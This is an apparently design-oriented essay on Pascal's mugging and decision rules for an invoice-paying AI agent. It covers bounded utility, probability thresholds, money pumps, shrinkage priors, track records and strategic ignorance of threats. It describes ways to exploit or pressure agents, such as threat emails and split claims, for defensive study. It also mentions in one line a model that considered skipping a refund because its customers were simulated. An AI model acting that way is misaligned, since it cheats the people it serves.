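Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that an agent need not be either fanatical or opposed to fanaticism. He points out that real choices are seldom between a tiny chance of success and no chance. For example, a voter's candidate may already have a 50% chance of winning, which one vote raises very slightly. Someone who finds it absurd to give up a sure benefit for a tiny probability of success should find it equally absurd to give one up for a tiny increase in a middling probability.

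But an agent that always refuses such sacrifices can accept a series of trades that guarantees a loss. A simplified version of Tarsney's proof uses a draw that pays the agent $1,001 whichever of 1,000 equally likely tickets wins. A trader offers to add $1 to the payout on every ticket in return for taking $1,001 off ticket 1. An agent that disregards one-in-1,000 chances sees an almost certain gain of $1 and accepts. The trader then makes the same offer for ticket 2, and so on. After 1,000 trades, every ticket has gained $1,000 and lost $1,001, so the agent is certain to receive $1,000, which is $1 less than it would have received without trading.

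The lower the cut-off, the longer such a series must be. At a cut-off of one in 10¹⁵, the series would need at least 10¹⁵ steps. At one in 100,000, a program making slightly more than one trade a second could complete the series within a day.

Tarsney solves this by letting the agent have incomplete preferences, so that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor regards them as equally good. It can accept a trade without being required to, but it must then treat that choice as a commitment. Such an agent could make 999 of the trades and refuse the last, because the last would leave it worse off than at the start. The policy only works if the agent remembers its earlier choices. A language model that begins each task with no record of earlier ones could repeat the whole series.

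### Limiting how much an outcome can matter

Instead of ignoring small probabilities, a designer can limit the stakes by bounding the agent's utility function. No outcome can then be better than some maximum or worse than some minimum, so a sufficiently unlikely outcome can't dominate the decision. This approach also has formal support, since the standard axioms behind expected utility theory require utility to be bounded, as Kosonen (2022) notes in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*.

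The right limit on losses for the invoice agent depends on a probability that it can't estimate. After accounting for the risk of fraud, the agent will pay only if the exotic worry adds less than $100 to the expected loss. The limit therefore has to be below $100 billion if the agent estimates the worry's probability at one in a billion, and below $100 million if it estimates one in a million. Companies can lose more than $100 million, and an agent with the lower limit would treat losses of $100 million and $100 billion as equal.

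A gradual limit, which utility approaches without reaching, avoids this complete indifference but keeps much of the problem. In one of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, a person faces a coin toss that gives them an enormous number of happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. They can multiply the happy years by 10⁷⁰ if they accept one extra second of misery on tails. If the value of the original years was already close to the limit, the limit implies that they should refuse. Beckstead and Thomas find a lower limit even less plausible than an upper one, because further years of suffering don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate. A lower limit also gives an agent little reason to prevent a further disaster when it believes things are already terrible.

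Bounding utility does not always prevent small probabilities from dominating decisions. Tarsney considers someone who thinks humanity will probably survive and have a wonderful future, with utility close to the upper limit. Saving one life in such a future adds almost nothing to its utility, so this person may prefer a tiny reduction in extinction risk to saving a life for certain. Kosonen adds that if the value of a population is the sum of the values of its members' lives, bounded theories can recommend gambles that are better for nobody and worse for some.

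### Ignoring small probabilities

In 1714, Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has recently defended the idea. According to Wilkinson, Monton argues that a person lives only once and makes too few decisions for unlikely gains to average out. Wilkinson replies that moral decisions add up across everyone who makes them. His reply has some force for an AI model, since thousands of copies may be making the same kind of decision at once.

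A discount threshold solves the original invoice problem. With a threshold of one in 100,000, the agent gives the exotic worry no weight, calculates an expected loss of $200 from paying, and pays. But whether a danger's probability is above the threshold depends on how the agent describes the danger.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a criminal has hijacked the supplier's account. The stolen money could go to any of 10,000 accounts, all equally likely, so the chance of a hijack that sends it to a particular account is one in a million. If the agent lists these as separate outcomes, each falls below the threshold, so it ignores all 10,000 and concludes that there is no risk of fraud. The risk is still 1%, and the agent has only described it in more detail. An agent that thinks longer will tend to produce more detail, so a threshold applied to separate scenarios can make it less cautious the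 more carefully it works out how something could go wrong.

An agent can also overlook a large cumulative risk by considering its actions one at a time. If each action has a one-in-200,000 chance of destroying a customer's records, an agent with this threshold will ignore the risk every time. Across a million independent actions, the chance of at least one such loss is more than 99%. Similarly, an airline that applied the same threshold to each flight would ignore the risk of a fatal crash.

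### Repairs to the threshold

Tarsney and Beckstead and Thomas discuss several more careful versions, which one can test on the invoice agent.

Under a relative threshold, the agent ignores outcomes that are much less likely than the most likely one, for instance 100,000 times less likely. This doesn't solve the grouping problem. No fraud has a 99% chance, and each of the 10,000 fraud cases is 990,000 times less likely than that, so the agent still ignores them all.

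Another version discards the least likely outcomes until their combined probability reaches one in 100,000. This keeps the fraud risk, because the agent can discard only ten of the 10,000 cases, leaving a risk of 0.999%. But it may not remove the exotic catastrophe. If the agent describes ordinary, harmless payments in so much detail that each version has a probability below one in a billion, it will discard those first and reach the limit before it gets to the catastrophe.

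Tail discounting avoids both problems by sorting outcomes from worst to best. Except to break ties, the agent ignores the worst outcomes, up to a total probability of 1 in 100,000, and the best outcomes, up to the same total. All the fraud cases are together near the bad end, so dividing them up makes no difference. The exotic disaster is the worst outcome, so the agent ignores it first. With the original 2% risk of fraud, the expected loss from paying is still about $200, and the agent pays.

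A rule that counts only the probability above a cut-off is still extremely sensitive near it. Suppose the cut-off is one in 100,000 and a disaster would cost a trillion dollars. The agent ignores the disaster if its probability is exactly one in 100,000, but if the probability is 1.0001 in 100,000, the excess of one in a billion adds $1,000 to the expected loss and makes the agent hold the invoice. No one could estimate the probability that precisely. Beckstead and Thomas also doubt that any threshold could exclude only the objectionable long shots, since a bet just above it seems no more reasonable than one just below.

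Tail discounting also fails when the disaster might happen anyway. Suppose there is already a 10% chance of a trillion-dollar financial crash, and the agent thinks that paying the invoice raises it by one in a billion. Ignoring the worst 1 in 100,000 of outcomes, by probability, lowers the chance of a crash by the same amount whether the agent pays or holds the invoice, so the one-in-a-billion difference remains. The speculative risk again adds $1,000 to the expected cost of paying. Tarsney makes the same point about reducing the risk of human extinction when that risk is already substantial. A mugger who knew the rule would get around it by threatening to slightly raise the chance of a disaster that was already likely.

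Quantile discounting, which Tarsney describes without endorsing, handles that case. The agent ranks each option's possible results from worst to best, then compares the two options at each percentile. If one option is better at all but a very narrow range of percentiles, the agent chooses it, however much worse it is in that range. When the agent considers only the crash, paying is $300 better at almost every percentile, so it pays. But an agent that always follows this rule will accept all 1,000 of the ticket trades and lose money for certain.

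| Rule | Ignores the original exotic worry | Keeps a 1% danger split into 10,000 cases | Ignores a one-in-a-billion increase in a likely disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold | yes | no | depends on the description |
| Relative threshold | yes | no | depends on the description |
| Discard the least likely outcomes | depends on the description | yes | depends on the description |
| Tail discounting | yes | yes | no |
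| Quantile discounting | yes | yes | yes, but allows a series of losing trades |

Thresholds also expose an agent to a different kind of exploitation, which doesn't require a long series. Under the independence axiom of expected utility theory, an agent that prefers one gamble to another should still prefer it when both depend on the same preliminary event. An agent that ignores probabilities below one in 100,000 can violate this axiom. It prefers a one-in-10,000 chance of $1 million, which has an expected value of $100, to a sure $50. But if it will receive its chosen option only if a preliminary draw with a 1% chance succeeds, the probability of winning the million dollars falls to one in a million. The agent then ignores that possibility and prefers the 1% chance of $50.

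A trader can charge the agent a cent to swap the gamble for the $50 before the draw. If the draw succeeds, the trader can charge a dollar to swap back. Either way, the agent ends up where it would have been without trading, but with less money. This is a money pump, a set of choices that each look good to the agent but together guarantee a loss. An agent could escape by looking ahead or by sticking to its original plan. Kosonen examines several such strategies and still considers money pumps based on independence a difficult challenge for anyone who wants to ignore small probabilities. In a company, an approval process with several stages might play the role of the preliminary draw, with the agent ignoring a risk at the first stage and paying to avoid it at the last.

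### Penalising claims of unusual influence

According to the encyclopedia entry *Pascal's mugging*, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a different approach, the leverage penalty, in a comment under Yudkowsky's post. It lowers the probability of a claim in proportion to how many people the claim would put in someone's power. If one person controls the fate of N others who have no similar control, then at most about one person in N can be in that position. An agent told it has such control should therefore divide its probability for the claim by about N. The probability then falls as fast as the stakes rise, so the mugger gains nothing by threatening more people.

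This gives a reason for the pattern Baumann wanted, and it works reasonably well at ordinary scales. Suppose an agent must decide whether it really controls the electricity supply of 10 million people. The penalty requires evidence that is about 10 million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Verified access to the control system, together with meter readings that respond to its commands, could provide that evidence, so an agent that did control a power grid could still recognise its responsibility.

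At Yudkowsky's scale, however, no possible observation could overcome the penalty. Yudkowsky himself objected to this, because an agent would have to keep disbelieving the mugger even after watching him perform apparent miracles. The penalty also doesn't cover Bostrom's mugger, who offers extra days of life to Pascal alone, so there is no large group in which Pascal would be unusually influential. Similarly, the trillion-dollar loss in the invoice example might fall on a single company. A designer could extend the penalty to money or days of life, but the argument that only one person in N can be in control would no longer justify it.

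### When opposite possibilities cancel

Perhaps no penalty is necessary, because for every story in which paying causes a disaster, there is another in which refusing to pay causes one. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post points out that typing a random string of letters might cause immense suffering in some outside world but might just as well prevent it, and nobody avoids typing because of the risk.

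Yudkowsky had anticipated this argument and thought it worked against Pascal's original wager about God, where the rewards are infinite and each possible god has a rival with opposite demands. With finite stakes, it works only if the opposing probabilities are almost equal. If the invoice agent thinks that paying and holding each carry a risk of around one in a billion of causing a trillion-dollar disaster, it will pay only if the risk from paying exceeds the risk from holding by less than one in 10 billion. The two estimates therefore have to agree to within about 10%, or to within 0.01% if the stakes are a quadrillion dollars. An agent that makes up both numbers can get them that close only by deciding to treat them as equal.

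That decision is reasonable when the agent has only stories it invented and no evidence favouring either side. Evidence breaks the symmetry when it is more likely under one hypothesis than under its opposite. A mugger's threat seems to be evidence of this kind, and another commenter replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Others answered that this mugger claims not to be an ordinary person and has an obvious motive to lie. Paying also encourages more threats, so it could make things worse even if the mugger is sincere.

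Even so, these considerations are very unlikely to balance exactly. If the threat makes disaster from refusing even slightly more probable than disaster from paying, large enough stakes will turn that difference into an overwhelming reason to pay. The cancellation argument therefore explains why an agent can ignore worries it has generated itself. When a worry is backed by a little evidence, the agent still needs a rule for how much evidence is enough to take it seriously.

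### Thresholds in an AI agent

The 2015 essay *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* proposes building a probability cut-off into an AI that otherwise maximises expected utility. A 10% chance of a dollar is worth ten cents in the sense that someone who takes ten such deals will have a dollar on average. The essay argues that expected value has no similar meaning for a one-in-a-quadrillion chance when the agent will never see enough such deals. A designer could therefore set the cut-off according to how many chances the agent will have.

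An agent that pays 1,000 invoices a month will pay 120,000 in ten years. If each payment independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing an accident, the chance of any accident in that time would be about one in 8,000, so the agent could reasonably ignore the risk. At one in 100,000 per payment, the chance would be 70%, so a threshold for ignoring risks at that level would be far too high. But if a million companies use the same model at this rate for ten years, it will make 120 billion payments, and the one-in-a-billion accident will happen about 120 times. The developer therefore has to count decisions across all copies of the model. These calculations assume that the risks of different payments are independent, but the speculative worry is largely a doubt about whether payments can cause such disasters at all, and that doubt doesn't average out over repeated payments.

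A numerical threshold also requires the agent to estimate probabilities accurately. Language models often misjudge their own chance of success by tens of percentage points, so there is little reason to expect them to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion. An agent that knows the threshold can also choose an estimate above or below it to support the answer it already prefers.

A designer who can't choose between the theories might want the agent to give some weight to each. Beckstead and Thomas show that this can make the agent reckless again. If the agent combines theories by the usual rules of expected utility, and prefers an option whenever some theory ranks it higher and none ranks it lower, its overall utility is a weighted sum of the theories' utilities. A single reckless theory with any positive weight makes that sum unbounded. To avoid this, the designer has to combine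 the theories in some other way, for example by having the agent follow only the theory that seems most likely to be right.

### Deciding which worries get attention

The arguments about fanaticism concern theories that rank every possible gamble. An invoice agent doesn't need such a theory. It has to decide which worries deserve more thought and which can change what it does about a particular payment, and it can do this without ranking a one-in-a-googol chance of paradise.

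If the agent has a safe default, wrongly stopping deliberation also matters less than holding a wrong theory of value, because the default limits how much an answer can be worth. The designer can therefore use a fairly crude rule for what the agent thinks about without accepting what that rule would imply for ethics in general. For example, an agent can use no tokens on the Indus Valley without judging that life there was unimportant.

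Given the grouping problem, the agent should probably combine dangers before dismissing any of them, most naturally by grouping those that call for the same response. Comparing account numbers would expose a hijack whichever of the 10,000 accounts was going to receive the money, so the agent should treat the 10,000 possible hijacks as one danger with a probability of 1%. The check then remains worthwhile however finely the agent describes the fraud. The designer should likewise add up risks across all the agent's actions and copies.

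For worries like the exotic one, the agent can require evidence instead of relying on a probability. A danger can affect the decision about an invoice only if it has happened before or if something about that invoice makes it more likely. Hijacked accounts meet this requirement, but the exotic worry doesn't, so it adds nothing to the expected loss and the agent pays unless the check finds something. The requirement doesn't depend on how absurd the worry is or how large its stakes are.

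This rule has a drawback that the designer should acknowledge. If each payment really had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing disaster, the expected loss from 1,000 payments a month would be $1 million, and spending $300,000 to hold them all would be worthwhile. Excluding the worry assumes that the figure is an unsupported guess, and whether that assumption is justified depends on how an agent should correct estimates with so little support. The designer should examine the assumption once for the whole system, and can add protections that don't depend on it, such as a limit on the size of any payment.

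The evidence requirement also changes how the agent handles a mugger. Suppose an email says that a trillion-dollar disaster will follow unless the agent pays a $10,000 invoice today. Anyone can write that, so it is hardly evidence of a disaster, but it is good evidence of fraud because criminals have more reason than honest suppliers to send it. If the email raises the chance of fraud from 2% to 20%, the expected loss from paying is $2,000. The agent should hold the invoice, report the email, and stop considering the threatened disaster.

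## Correcting inflated estimates with priors and track records

An agent can keep a speculative hypothesis in its calculation and correct the estimate. An evidence requirement instead removes the hypothesis, as does a discount threshold, by treating its probability as zero. An agent that maximises expected value will choose badly if its estimates are too high, and its estimates for the most alarming possibilities usually are.

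### Why the worst-looking worry is usually overestimated

Suppose a manager has to choose one of three projects, all worth exactly zero. The manager's estimate of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation (a measure of typical error) of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, as likely to be too low as too high. But the manager picks the project with the highest estimate, which averages 0.85, and so should expect to be disappointed. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

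The effect is smaller when the options' true values are further apart. In *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (2007), Smith and Winkler give figures for three projects whose true values are evenly spaced. With a spacing of 1, the manager picks the best project 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54, more than twice what the original paper reported. With a spacing of 3, these figures are 98% and 0.07.

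More options make the effect larger. With 30 equally good ones, the highest estimate is about two standard deviations too high, as Luke Muehlhauser notes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Suppose the invoice agent's worries are all baseless, but its estimates of what they add to the expected cost of paying are typically off by $100. The worst-looking of three worries will seem to add about $85 on average. The agent would still pay, since the $200 risk of fraud leaves a margin of $100. The worst-looking of 30 will seem to add about $200, which is enough to make the agent hold the invoice. The agent can therefore reach the wrong decision just by thinking for longer, even if none of its estimates is biased.

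### Shrinking an estimate towards a prior

Statisticians correct for this by combining an estimate with a prior, which is what they would have expected before seeing it. The adjusted figure lies between the two, closer to whichever is more reliable. GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) gives the example of a beer-rating site that added ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, the site's average, to each beer's real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, while a beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

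Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote the post to criticise donors who took rough estimates of a charity's value at face value. His adjustment also applies to Pascal's mugging. If the prior is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and an estimate X has a normally distributed error with standard deviation e, the adjusted value is

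X × s² / (s² + e²)

With s = $10, an estimate of $30 shrinks only to $24 if its error is $5, but to $3 if its error is $30.

Karnofsky assumes that for wild guesses the error e is as large as the estimate X, which makes the adjusted value 100X/(100 + X²).

| Estimate X | Adjusted value |
|---|---|
| $1 | $0.99 |
| $5 | $4.00 |
| $10 | $5.00 |
| $20 | $4.00 |
| $100 | $0.99 |
| $1,000 | $0.10 |

The adjusted value peaks at $5 and then falls, so a larger claim can deserve less weight than a smaller one. This happens because the error grows with the estimate, and a figure that could easily be off by $1,000 provides almost no information about a quantity that is usually within $10 of zero. The adjustment reduces the exotic worry's expected loss from $1,000 to ten cents, so the agent pays the invoice.

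A flat discount doesn't have this effect. If an agent assumes any such estimate has a 99.99% chance of being worthless, it divides the estimate by 10,000, and a mugger can offset that by promising 10,000 times as much.

More evidence can raise the adjusted value of a large claim. In GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* (2011), Karnofsky considers several equally rough estimates that agree. If four independent estimates all value a worry at $20, its adjusted value is $10, up from $4 with one estimate. If all four value it at $1,000, its adjusted value is still only 40 cents. The estimates have to be independent, and Karnofsky warns that formal estimates often share data and assumptions. An agent that reasons about the same worry four times has this problem too, since all four attempts come from the same model.

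The philosopher Toby Ord questioned whether the error should grow as fast as the estimate. If the error is half as large as the estimate, the adjusted value follows a similar pattern, peaking at $10 when the estimate X is $20. But if the error grows only with the square root of X, another of Ord's suggestions, the adjusted value is 100X/(100 + X), which is $91 for an estimate of $1,000 and keeps rising toward $100 as the estimate grows. Karnofsky replied that under his assumption, the chance that the right answer is zero or less stays the same as the estimate grows, which he thinks is reasonable for back-of-the-envelope figures.

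### When extreme values are real

A normal prior assigns almost no probability to extreme values. In a comment on Karnofsky's second post, the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that under such a prior, the chance that a charity is seven standard deviations better than the median is one in hundreds of billions. Yet vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones. Someone who held a normal prior could not believe, even in hindsight, that smallpox vaccination had done far more good than an ordinary charity, because they would always find an error or a hoax more likely.

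An agent with such a prior would underestimate some real risks. If the invoice agent used the $10 prior for fraud as well as for exotic worries, it would shrink a well-documented fraud risk of $200, with an error of $50, to less than $8.

Shulman and Ord wanted a prior with a heavier tail, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly. Karnofsky agreed that a normal prior was unrealistic, but he expected the same general result from any prior in which the chance of a value of at least X falls faster than X rises, though he had not proved this. The table shows why the rate of decline matters by comparing what happens when a claim becomes 100 times larger.

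| Chance that the true value is at least X | Change in that chance | Change in chance × stakes |
|---|---|---|
| falls as 1/X² | 10,000 times smaller | 100 times smaller |
| falls as 1/X | 100 times smaller | none |
| falls as 1/√X | 10 times smaller | 10 times larger |

In the last row, a mugger can always succeed by raising the stakes. The middle row is the borderline. If a Cauchy distribution (a bell-shaped curve whose tail falls as 1/X) with a scale of $10 replaces the normal prior in Karnofsky's model, the adjusted value levels off at about $9.50 instead of falling towards zero.

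A prior that falls quickly as claims grow can be exploited by splitting one large claim into many small ones. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes a mugger who asks for a penny 2,000 times, with a smaller promise each time, instead of asking for $20 once. The agent may accept every small offer although it would refuse the combined deal. With Karnofsky's formula, a single $1,000 claim is worth ten cents, but a hundred $10 claims are worth $5 each, or $500 together. The agent should therefore apply its prior to the total that one source claims, however many messages the source sends.

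The tail of the error distribution matters too. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) summarises how, as someone selects ever higher scores on an imperfect measure, a very high score still indicates a high true value if true values have a heavy tail and independent errors have a light one. If the errors have the heavier tail, an extreme score is mostly error. The exotic worry's probability is a product of several rough guesses, so its errors probably have a heavy tail.

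Errors can mislead even when they average out to zero. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives an example in which true values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Estimates have an error with a standard deviation of 2 when the true value is between −1 and 1, and no error otherwise. As the estimate becomes more extreme, the expected true value approaches zero, because a big error in an ordinary case is far more likely than a true value that extreme. An agent would have the same problem if its estimates were accurate for real dangers but erratic for harmless payments. Nearly all of its highest estimates of danger would then come from harmless payments.

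When records exist, a designer can estimate the prior from them. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) does this for the results of many experiments and gives each result its own shrinkage factor. This is equivalent to using a heavy-tailed prior, so a truly exceptional result can stay large after the correction. A company could do the same with its records of duplicate bills and hijacked accounts.

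For the exotic worry, it isn't even clear whether the prior should cover worries about this supplier, about payments in general, or about anything an agent has ever imagined. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) objects to presenting Bayesian adjustment as a simple fix, since finding the right prior can be harder than the original problem. The choice of prior makes a large difference. David Barry, commenting on Karnofsky's first post, started with a charity that seemed to save a life for $100 and assumed that this was among the best 5% of results. The typical cost of saving a life is then about $260 if most charities' costs differ by no more than a factor of ten, and about $4,500 if they differ by a factor of 10,000.

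### Hypotheses that have to keep their promises

An agent that makes similar decisions repeatedly can judge hypotheses by their results. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes how such an agent should learn. It begins with a version of an example from Savage, in which an agent chooses between a certain 0.6 and a bet that pays 0 or 1 depending on a remote binary digit of π. An agent that can't compute the digit should learn to take the 0.6.

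In the theory, the agent faces a new decision each round and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a rule that recommends an action and promises a reward for taking it. The agent also states how much reward it expects. It must meet two conditions:

- Its expectations must not be higher than its actual rewards on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it by taking the action it recommends. The agent can go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

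Both conditions are needed because an agent could trivially satisfy either one alone. It could meet the second by always expecting a reward of 1, since no hypothesis could predict more, and it could meet the first by expecting no reward and never trying anything better.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that an agent can meet both conditions by running an auction. Every hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it promises, up to its total wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder and expects a reward equal to the winning bid. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round, so a hypothesis that has lost its wealth can eventually bid again.

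Suppose the invoice agent has two hypotheses. "Check and pay" has an estimated reward of 0.6, which matches its actual reward. "Hold everything" has an estimated reward of 0.9, supposedly because holding prevents disasters, but its actual reward is only 0.25. Each hypothesis starts with wealth of 1 and gets an allowance of 0.1 per round.

| Round | Bid of "check and pay" | Bid of "hold everything" | Action | Reward | Wealth of "hold everything" afterwards |
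|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | Hold | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.45 | Check and pay | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.55 | Check and pay | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.65 | Hold | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.35 | Check and pay | 0.60 | 0.45 |

In round 1, "hold everything" pays 0.9 and gets back 0.25. It then has too little wealth to win until round 4, when its allowances have built up enough for another test, which it also fails. In the full theory, allowances shrink over time, so these tests become rarer but never stop. If holding invoices began to pay off, the agent would eventually find out.

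This also limits what an agent can lose by inventing hypotheses. Under Weitzman's rule, an agent that imagined a million boxes could have to pay $5 to inspect each one. Here, all the hypotheses share a limited allowance. One formula in the paper gives hypothesis number i an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n. With that formula and no starting wealth, the agent's expectations can exceed its rewards by a total of only about 24 over a million rounds, however many hypotheses it has.

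The theory also guarantees that if the agent can always identify an option worth at least some amount, such as a reliable safe default, its average reward will eventually be at least that high. But this can take an extremely long time. With the same formula, the tenth hypothesis on the list would need about 6 × 10²⁵ rounds of allowances before it could bid more than 0.6. Other formulas are faster, but Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that their agents behave reasonably only in the limit.

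A more basic problem is that a one-off catastrophe can't build a track record. Suppose paying really carries a one-in-a-billion risk of disaster. "Check and pay" will deliver its promised 0.6 on every invoice until the disaster happens. A hypothesis that recommends holding can accurately promise only 0.25, so the agent has no reason to test it. When the disaster happens, "check and pay" loses at most 0.6, because rewards can't go below 0.

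A designer could change the reward scale so that 0 represents a trillion-dollar loss and 1 represents no loss. A $300 late fee would then lower the reward by only 0.3 billionths, so the agent would need a very long time to learn that late fees matter. It still wouldn't learn about a trillion-dollar disaster before one happened. Track records are therefore useful for recurring dangers such as fraud, and for sources that make many claims, but they can't show that a single unprecedented claim is false.

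### Dangers the agent has not thought of

Priors and track records help only with possibilities that the agent has considered. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that a Bayesian correction is trustworthy only if the truth is among the hypotheses it covers. Being unaware that accounts can be hijacked is a different problem from being uncertain how common hijacked accounts are.

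Most models in economics start from a complete list of the ways the world could be. *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014) reports a 1998 proof by Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini that standard models of this kind cannot represent unawareness. The usual method of updating beliefs also fails. In *Unforeseen Evidence*, Piermont (2019) describes a patient who is considering three possible conditions. A doctor then distinguishes two forms of the third condition and rules one out. The patient had never given the two forms separate probabilities, so he has no earlier figure to update.

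This makes it hard to say how much an agent should spend looking for new dangers. The value of information is an average over the possible answers, and here the agent can't list them. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) adds two numbers to the calculation. One is ξ, the chance that an action will reveal something the agent could not have foreseen, and the other is v*, what the agent guesses such a discovery would be worth. The value of the action is then

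ξ × v* + (1 − ξ) × (its expected value if nothing unforeseen turns up)

Suppose an hour of searching has a one-in-1,000 chance of revealing a new kind of danger. That chance is worth $1 if v* is $1,000, and $1,000 if v* is $1 million. The agent can't tell which guess is better, so an imagined discovery can dominate its decision just as an imagined disaster can. *Partial Awareness* (2018) considers an assumption at the other extreme, that the agent places no value on differences it can't describe. Such an agent would never look for unknown dangers.

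*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) describes a more helpful principle from the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson. An agent's present confidence in a claim should equal the confidence it expects to have after becoming aware of new possibilities. Suppose the invoice agent knows that an hour of imagining disasters will leave it more worried, whatever it comes up with. It should then either be more worried already or give less weight to what it imagines.

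A safe default offers some protection against unknown dangers, since holding an invoice prevents any harm that paying it would have caused. But holding may also have unknown dangers. The designer can look for these better than the agent can, for instance by reading other companies' incident reports, because a danger new to one agent may already be known elsewhere.

### Questions to ask of a claim

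Before thinking further about a claim, an agent can ask what it would observe if the claim were true. If someone has replaced every supplier's account number, the records will show it. If a payment will trigger a disaster through some unknown chain of events, the agent would expect the invoice to look the same as usual, so checking it again won't help.

The agent should also ask who benefits if it believes the claim. If a criminal could benefit, as with the threatening email, the agent should look for evidence that a criminal could not easily fake. Sometimes the agent itself benefits, as when a model considered skipping a refund because its customers were simulated. Karnofsky's rule of demanding more evidence for claims that would require more action is useful here.

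Finally, the agent can check how often similar claims have come true. Suppose 10,000 earlier emails predicted disasters and all were wrong. If the cases are independent, the rule of three puts the chance that the next one is right at no more than about three in 10,000, with 95% confidence. That limit is far too high to rule out a trillion-dollar loss by expected value, because the break-even probability for the exotic worry is one in ten billion. Lowering the limit below that would take about 30 billion false predictions.

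Past investigations are a better guide to whether to keep thinking. If 10,000 of them never improved a decision, the next one also has at most about a three in 10,000 chance of doing so. If the agent would otherwise hold the invoice, a better decision saves at most $300, so the investigation is worth at most about nine cents.

The result depends on which claims the agent counts as similar. If it groups a report of changed account numbers with 10,000 outlandish emails, it will skip a one-second check that could expose a real fraud. It should group claims by what would confirm them and keep a separate record for claims it can check against the company's own files.

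## Hypotheses that can do harm by being considered

Besides using computation, considering a hypothesis can do harm. An agent that takes threats into account gives people a reason to make them, and an agent that reasons about a manipulative mind may end up doing what that mind wants. In such cases it can be better for the agent not to consider a hypothesis, even when it has computation to spare.

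### Why free information is usually safe

In 1967, I. J. Good proved that an ideal agent never lowers its expected utility by collecting free information before it decides. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey. In simplified notation, Good's result is

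Σ P(E) × maxₐ EU(a | E) ≥ maxₐ Σ P(E) × EU(a | E)

Here E is a possible result of looking, Σ sums over the possible results, and EU(a | E) is the expected utility of action a given that result. On the left side the agent chooses after looking, and on the right side it chooses before looking, as in Howard's formula for the value of information. The left side can't be smaller than the right, because the agent can always ignore what it saw.

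The proof assumes that the agent obeys the standard axioms of expected utility, which an agent with a discount threshold violates. In the money pump described earlier, such an agent chose the $50 before the preliminary draw but would switch to the million-dollar gamble if the draw succeeded, so it would rather choose without learning the result. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow describe a similar case and argue that Good's theorem is less obvious than it seems.

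In another of their examples, an agent can glance at a clock that has 60 unmarked positions, but it can tell where the hand is only to within one position. It can also bet on whether the position is odd or even, at 60 cents to win a dollar. If the hand is at 53, the agent learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so the agent bets on even and loses. The same thing happens at every position, so the agent does better not to look.

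For an agent dealing with others, a more important assumption is that looking doesn't affect anything that determines whether an action succeeds. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz imagines an agent that can take a black box or a white one, and can first look out of the window to see if it is raining. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if she expected the agent to look, and $2 in the white box if she didn't. The agent thinks each is equally likely. If it doesn't look, it takes the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If it looks, it becomes confident that the predictor foresaw this and takes the black box, which by its original estimate is worth only 50 cents. The agent learns about the boxes from the fact that it looked, not from the weather. This reasoning assumes causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it causes.

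According to Wheeler, Bayesian tradition holds that such exceptions always involve a hidden loss from learning. If so, a designer can keep the usual rule for valuing information and subtract that loss. But the loss may come from the agent's reputation for looking at messages, and then no calculation about a single message will include it.

### A threat that costs $10 to send

Suppose a blackmailer can spend $10 to send the invoice agent a message threatening $500 of damage unless it pays $100. An agent that reads the message and compares the damage with the payment will pay, and the blackmailer will make $90. If the blackmailer knows that the agent never reads threats, he won't send one, because he would just lose $10. Choosing not to learn something because of how others would respond is called strategic ignorance.

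| Agent's policy | What the sender expects to gain | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Reads threats and pays | $90 | The agent loses $100 |
| Openly never reads threats | −$10 | Nobody sends a threat |
| Secretly never reads threats | $90 | The threat arrives, and the sender may do the damage |
| Reads threats but openly never pays | −$10 | Nobody sends a threat |

As the third row shows, ignorance has to be visible to deter anyone, and it also has to be convincing. If the sender thinks the agent will read the threat and pay with probability q, the expected profit is 100q − 10 dollars, which is positive whenever q is above 10%. A sender who can email a million agents for the same $10 profits if just one of them pays, so no single agent's policy will discourage that sender.

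An agent that stops reading its messages to avoid threats can also miss genuine warnings. Suppose that reading them exposes the agent to one successful threat a month, at a cost of $100. The same inbox occasionally brings a true warning that a supplier's account has been hijacked. The agent can then hold a $10,000 payment at a cost of $300, which saves $9,700. Closing the inbox therefore loses money if at least one such warning would have arrived every eight years. If the policy of not reading messages is public, criminals also know which warnings nobody will see.

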